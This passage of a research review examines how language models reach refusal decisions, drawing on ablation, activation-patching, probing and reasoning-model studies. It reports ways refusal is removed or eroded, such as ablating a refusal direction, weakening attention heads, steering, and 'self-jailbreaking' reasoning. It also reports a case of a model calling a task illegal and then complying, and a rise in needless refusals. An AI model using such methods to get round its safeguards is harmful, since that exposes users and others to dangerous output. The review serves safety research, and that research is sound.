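One study can end refusal by removing a single part while another removes part after part without effect, even when the mechanism is nearly the same in both. A hypothetical model illustrates how this can happen.

Suppose a network has ten parts, and each adds 1 to a refusal score when a request is harmful, for a total of 10. The network refuses if the total is above a threshold and otherwise answers.

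If ten parts of a model each add 1 to a total, and the model refuses only when the total exceeds 9.5, removing any one part lowers the total to 9 and ends refusal. A researcher who tested only the fourth part would find that refusal depended on it completely, and might conclude that it was a gate. But removing any of the other nine would have the same effect. None of the parts evaluates the request, and all ten have equal control over refusal.

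If the threshold is 8.5, the model still refuses after losing any one part, because the remaining 9 is enough. The same researcher could test all ten parts one at a time and conclude that none of them matters, even though losing any two would end refusal.

| Refusal needs a total above | One part lost | Two parts lost | Only one part active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | answers | answers | answers |
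| 8.5 | refuses | answers | answers |
| 0.5 | refuses | refuses | refuses |

The parts are identical in every row, and only the threshold differs. Removing one component can therefore have a dramatic effect because the network was already close to the threshold, even if that component has no special role. This could explain why Kazemi and colleagues found several neurons that each seem to control refusal, while searches in other models failed. The invented model does not prove that real ones work this way.

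Whether a part is necessary also depends on the request. If the threshold stays at 8.5 but a milder request makes each part add only 0.9, the total is 9. Removing one part lowers it to 8.1, and the network answers. That part is needed to refuse the milder request but not the stronger one, so a study's conclusion may depend on how many of its prompts produce totals near the threshold.

Size can have a similar effect. If a larger network divides the same total of 10 among 100 parts, each adds only 0.1. Even with the strict threshold of 9.5, removing one part leaves 9.9 and the model still refuses. Refusal ends only after five parts are removed. This would produce the kind of decline that Frank found in the effect of single-head ablation, without any change in how refusal works.

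Measuring the score avoids some of these difficulties. Losing one of the ten parts lowers the total by 10%, whatever the threshold. Frank's swaps also measure a score, which may be why they still detect a gate in models where removing a head has almost no effect. But they cannot show whether such a small change would ever alter a reply.

In at least one real model, the effects of removing individual neurons roughly add up. When Liu and colleagues removed pairs of important neurons from Qwen3-4B, the combined effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by about 2% on average. The effect of removing all 50 neurons was within 4% of the sum. Addition was less accurate for Llama-3.2-3B, where removing 50 neurons had 11% more effect than predicted, and removing 1,000 had 37% more.

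### Chains and parallel routes

At the strict threshold, all ten parts have to work, as in an old string of Christmas lights, where one dead bulb darkens the whole string. The parts work in parallel at the lowest threshold in the table, so any one of them is enough even if the other nine fail.

Activation swaps give opposite results depending on whether two parts of a model must act together or either one is enough. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains this with two parts, A and B, that feed a third. Suppose the third part causes refusal only when A and B are both active. On a harmful prompt, replacing the activation of either A or B with its activation from a harmless prompt stops the refusal, so the test of necessity identifies both. On a harmless prompt, giving only one of them its activation from a harmful prompt does nothing, because the other is still inactive,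 so the test of sufficiency identifies neither. If either A or B is enough to cause refusal, the test of sufficiency identifies both and the test of necessity identifies neither.

Now suppose that either A or B alone is enough to cause the refusal. The test of necessity finds neither, because when the researcher disables one, the other still causes the refusal. The test of sufficiency finds both. A researcher who ran only one kind of test could therefore miss every part except the last. Both arrangements can occur in real language models, according to the guide. Backup heads are an example of the second arrangement.

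*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third arrangement, in which the contributions are summed. According to the paper, common search methods cannot fully recover parallel parts, because removing one connection may change the result too little to detect. These methods may keep one of several equivalent routes and discard the others, so the circuit they find looks much more like a chain than the network is.

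Frank's gate passed both tests with small scores, 1.1% for necessity and 0.3% for sufficiency. These scores better fit one contributor among many than a component that the whole signal must pass through or one that is sufficient by itself. Removing the gate weakened the amplifiers by at most 26%. If they received their signal only through the gate, removing it should have silenced them, so most of their input must come from elsewhere.

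A network can also combine the two arrangements. It could recognise harm, move towards refusal and choose the words in sequence, with many heads and neurons working in parallel at each stage. Removing a direction from the whole network would then disable an entire stage, while removing one head would disable only a small part of one. This would explain why Arditi and colleagues could nearly abolish refusal by removing one direction in models where no single head appears to control refusal.

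## When the decision is made, and whether it is yes or no

The last condition for a checkpoint is that the network makes a yes-or-no decision at a fixed moment before it answers. A mechanism spread over many parts could still meet this condition.

The point at which a model decides can mean a layer or a token. For each token, the network runs through its layers from first to last, and it might reach a decision halfway through. It then runs through all the layers again for the next token, and the decision could change.

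### Before the first word

Frank offers direct evidence for an early decision. In Qwen3-8B, Frank measured how much each layer favoured refusal words over answer words at the last token of the prompt, and again at the first token of the reply. The two profiles were almost identical, and Frank concludes that whether the model will refuse is settled before generation starts.

The activations at the last prompt token determine the probabilities for the first word of the reply, so they must contain some signal. The overlap shows that the signal persists for one more token, but not that it is final. Frank's prompts were also the political questions, most of which Qwen3-8B answered. GLM-4-9B never refused these questions but still showed a clear difference between sensitive and ordinary prompts, so an early difference is not necessarily a decision to refuse.

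Reblitz-Richardson looked for the layer at which refusal becomes fixed by swapping activations between matched harmful and harmless requests at different depths. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing harmful content with harmless content consistently weakened the refusal signal below layer 15 but not at layer 16. Adding harmful content at layer 16 still strengthened it. By that depth, the decision to refuse a harmful request seems to be fixed, but the decision to answer a harmless one does not. In OLMo-3-7B, removing harmful content still weakened the signal at the layer where the study measured refusal, so refusal appears to become fixed at different depths in the two models.

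A model may settle on the words of a refusal after it has decided to refuse. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) converted the activations at intermediate layers of Qwen2.5-7B into word predictions, as if each layer were the last. In 17 refusals containing "sorry", that word was never the top prediction at layer 18 of 28. It was the top prediction in 14 at layer 22 and in all 17 by layer 23. The paper cautions that this shows when particular words become the top prediction, not where the model decides to refuse.

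### The first few tokens

In 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions. The researchers compared safety-trained models with their base models as both read the same harmful answers, and at each position they measured how far apart the two models' predictions for the next token were:

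D = Σ p(w) ln(p(w) / q(w))

Here p(w) is the probability that the trained model gives to token w, and q(w) is the probability that the base model gives it. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the trained model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.9, while the base model gives it 0.1. Then D is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If the models agree, D is zero. In the Llama and Gemma models that Qi and colleagues tested, D was much larger over the first few tokens than over later ones.

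They trace this to how models are trained. People who write example refusals do not begin with a harmful answer and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful text that would earn a penalty, so training has little effect on what it would write later in a response.

Another of their experiments suggests that a reply's opening words influence whether the model refuses, so the decision may not happen at a fixed moment. When they started a base model's reply with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% in Llama-2-7B, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% in Gemma-7B. Base models have learned that a text beginning "I cannot" rarely continues with instructions. Conversely, many models refuse less often once they have started to answer.

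Newer training methods can suppress unsafe text later in the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged version of preference training with the standard version in three models. The staged version suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total. Between tokens 20 and 100, its average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard training. The concentration on the first few tokens therefore results from particular training methods and is not a fixed property of language models.

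### A checkpoint added partway through

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that many models can reverse their verdict halfway through a reply, which should not be possible if the verdict were settled once, before the reply. In their method, software pauses the reply at regular intervals and inserts the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. In one version, the model then writes up to 20 more tokens, and the software stops the reply if they contain a refusal. In the other, a probe reads the activations at the inserted tokens, and the software stops the reply if the probe detects harm. Their diagram of the method labels a point partway through the reply a "safety checkpoint".

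Probes at the inserted tokens distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy in several model families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and gpt-oss. Probes at the last token of the reply consistently did worse. In tests, the probe version stopped nearly all replies that were already harmful, even 2,500 tokens in, and rarely stopped replies to ordinary tasks.

The version that relies on the model's own refusals raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% after 500 tokens of a harmful reply. It worked less well in a distilled DeepSeek model. The probe still detected harm in that model's activations almost every time, but this information did not reliably lead to a refusal.

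The method in this study adds the checkpoint by pausing the reply and inserting tokens, which doesn't happen in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues call these "Safety Tokens", but the same tokens open the assistant's turn in every conversation. The network itself has a usable signal of harm and a tendency to refuse at the point where replies begin. When the opening tokens are inserted again partway through a reply, a model may refuse a request that it has already started to answer.

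By the middle of a harmful reply, the signal also draws on the harmful text already written, which a check of the request would not have. Zhang and colleagues found that the two kinds of conversation were hardest to tell apart immediately after the prompt, and became easier to tell apart at the inserted tokens as the reply grew longer. This fits better with an assessment that improves as the text accumulates than with a decision made before the reply begins.

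### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they reply, which leaves much more room for a decision to form or change. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four such open-weight models, using 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt, the model reasoned five times from scratch and wrote five replies after each piece of reasoning. A judge scored the replies from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

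The network's activations on the prompt are the same in every run, so if a firm verdict formed there, every run should end the same way. The researchers tested this by comparing the spread of scores across all replies to a prompt with the spread among replies that follow the same piece of reasoning. Suppose half the replies follow one piece of reasoning and all score 0, while the other half follow another and all score 1. The standard deviation is then 0.5 across all the replies but zero within each group, so the reasoning accounts for the whole difference.

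In all four models, fixing the reasoning substantially reduced the average spread. In GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation fell to 0.003, so the outcome was almost certain once the reasoning was written. Some prompts led to refusal every time, especially in Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The models may have decided to refuse those prompts before reasoning, but as Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, they could also have decided during the reasoning and reached the same conclusion each time.

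One experiment tested where the outcome became fixed by keeping the first sentence of the reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and letting the model finish from each point. It used prompts whose outcome depended heavily on the reasoning, so the results don't describe typical requests. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of a larger one, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.00 and 0.98. The same openings had broadly similar effects in another model trained to imitate the same larger model.

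In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually. This fits Reblitz-Richardson's small experiments, in which supplied reasoning could turn this model's answers into refusals and some of its refusals into answers. GPT-OSS-20B learned to reason about safety policies through reinforcement learning, whereas the DeepSeek model learned only by imitation. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may produce text that looks like deliberation but has less effect on the outcome, though the two models also differ in size.

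Activations and written reasoning can each maintain a refusal. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found that steering the same DeepSeek model reversed fewer refusals when they left its original reasoning in place than when they removed it. Reasoning that the model wrote under steering preserved part of the effect after the steering stopped. Reasoning can also erode a refusal without outside intervention. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that, after further training on harmless reasoning tasks, come to treat a harmful request as less harmful in their reasoning and then comply.

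### Losing a refusal at the start or at the end

Two studies located the point at which reasoning models lose the signal to refuse, one at the start of the reasoning and the other at the end. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it at every token. In models that often gave harmful answers, the probe's score rose, stayed high through most of the reasoning, and dropped sharply at the final tokens before the reply. Models with better safety records showed little or no drop. Weakening a small set of attention heads that suppressed refusal brought the rate of harmful replies below 10%.

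Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, compared distilled DeepSeek models with ordinary chat models from the same families and found that the refusal signal dropped sharply at the first token of the reasoning. The signals were fairly similar while the models read a harmful prompt, but separated as soon as the models began to write. The gap widened far more in the Llama pair than in the smaller Qwen pair.

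Both studies included the same three distilled DeepSeek models, so a difference in models can't be the whole explanation. The studies may have measured different things. Yin and colleagues trained their probe on refusals of harmful requests and answers from everyday conversations, so a high score could mean that the text is about something harmful, not that the model is about to refuse. Yang, Yu and colleagues used directions taken from attention heads that affect safety in the chat models. If the two signals are separate, a model could keep representing harm throughout its reasoning after its tendency to refuse had weakened.

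The first token of the reasoning does affect the outcome. When Yang, Yu and colleagues made the reasoning begin with a single safety-related word, harmful replies fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama-based model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the Qwen-based one. They then trained an artificial token that reduced the rates to 2.2% and 4.8% when placed just before the reasoning. A token trained in the same way but placed at the front of the prompt did not reduce them at all. The improvement came with more needless refusals in the Qwen-based model, which rose from 13.2% to 37.2%. Because one word added at the start of the reasoning can change the outcome, the outcome was not yet settled when the prompt ended.

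### A written check and a hidden gate

Some models carry out a recognisable safety check in writing. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarise the answer they would give, assess the summary against safety policies, and then answer or decline. The user sees only the final answer or refusal. The researchers built about 80,000 training examples, though 500 gave comparable results. One variant skips the check for ordinary questions.

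This check has a definite place in the text, and anyone with access to the reasoning can read its conclusion. But it is text that the network writes using the same layers as for everything else, not a component of the network. Cao and colleagues placed it after a draft of the answer because a disguised request may be easier to recognise as harmful from the answer it would produce.

A model's written reasoning may also fail to match its reply. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) give an example of a model writing that a task was illegal and then providing harmful instructions. They tested how well people, language models and probes could predict from a model's reasoning whether its reply would be safe. On one benchmark, a probe using the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model scored 69.1 on F1, a 0–100 measure that accounts for both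 missed cases and false alarms. GPT-4.1-nano, using the text, scored 52.1. The probe's lead over the best text-based method was smaller in two DeepSeek models.

After 20 sentences of reasoning, probes could make useful predictions about replies that came up to 50 sentences later. This shows that the activations contain early information about the outcome, but not that the outcome is already fixed. To show that it is fixed, researchers would have to change the later reasoning and find that the reply stays the same. Yamaguchi and colleagues' results suggest that the reply would often change.

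The evidence for early decisions is stronger outside safety. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict whether a model would use a tool before it had written any reasoning. Steering along the direction for this choice reversed it in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and the model often justified the new choice in its reasoning. Refusals might work similarly in some models, but deciding whether to use a tool is different from judging whether a request is safe.

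Developers can also train a model to decide earlier. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, found that several DeepSeek models were much safer with reasoning switched off. They trained a classifier to identify the requests a safer model refused. They then added a small prediction layer to the reasoning models and trained them so that their activations before any reasoning predicted the classifier's output. They removed the layer after training, so nothing extra runs when the model is used. The trained models tend to refuse harmful requests without reasoning first. On one set of harmful prompts, failures to refuse fell from 66.0% to 5.4% in a 7-billion-parameter model. This is close to an early yes-or-no decision, but the researchers had to train it in because the original models did not make it reliably.

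### Between refusing and answering

The condition also requires a yes-or-no verdict, but replies often fall between a refusal and a full answer. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 recent models. A judge model classified 17% of the replies as full compliance and 4% as partial compliance. It based these classifications on the content each reply provided, because models sometimes say they will refuse and then answer, or say they will answer and then don't.

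The 4% makes the models look nearly binary, but the remaining category includes bare refusals, refusals that cite a policy, moral criticism of the user, and substantial help with a safer alternative. Definitions also differ. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) treats general, non-actionable information as a type of refusal, even when the reply contains no explicit refusal. Li and colleagues would count the same reply as partial compliance if it contained a recognisable part of what the user asked for.

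A continuous signal can produce evasive replies, which fall between refusing and answering. When Frank gradually weakened the signal for sensitive content in Qwen3-8B, replies about Tiananmen went from refusal to evasion to factual answers. For harmful requests in Phi-4-mini, Frank reports a change from refusal to harmful answers and mentions no evasive stage. The lines between these categories are unclear, since all three judge models agreed on only 76% of the replies about political subjects.

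A model that gives partial help could still be making a yes-or-no decision first and then choosing how to decline. *ALTSTEER* (2026) relies on a similar separation, since it aims to make a model's refusals more explanatory and constructive without removing them.

### Judging the answer as well as the request

OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages replies between full compliance and refusal. The company's researchers describe two requests for the same technical information about igniting fireworks material, one worded neutrally and the other more suspiciously. The earlier model o3, trained to either comply or refuse, answered the first in full and refused the second. Its decision depended on what the wording implied about the user, although the information would have been equally dangerous in both cases. GPT-5, trained on safe completions, answered the neutral request with general guidance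 on standards and professional supervision but withheld the specific details.

The training first shows the model examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays at a general level, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each reply for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, both from 0 to 1, and multiplies them:

reward = h × s

Suppose a full answer to a risky question is very helpful but clearly unsafe (h = 1, s = 0). It gets a reward of 0, while a bare refusal (h = 0.1, s = 1) gets 0.1 and general guidance (h = 0.6, s = 1) gets 0.6. Under a reward like this, a model gets the most reward by giving as much help as it safely can.

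OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. In a comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, the safe-completion model was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on plainly malicious ones. Its safe replies to malicious requests scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity, although OpenAI thinks the additional failures are probably less severe.

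GPT-5 also scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 percentage points for dual-use requests and 10 for malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways. On a set of biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policies, rated 90% of GPT-5's replies and 85% of o3's as safe. They found GPT-5's reply more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%.

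These measurements cover only replies, so they cannot show how GPT-5 decides internally. The request still matters, because OpenAI's policy calls for a refusal when a user states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. GPT-5 could have a yes-or-no signal for such cases. For requests that call for a partial answer, a single yes or no could at most make the model cautious. It could not specify which details to leave out, so the model has to work that out as it reasons and writes.
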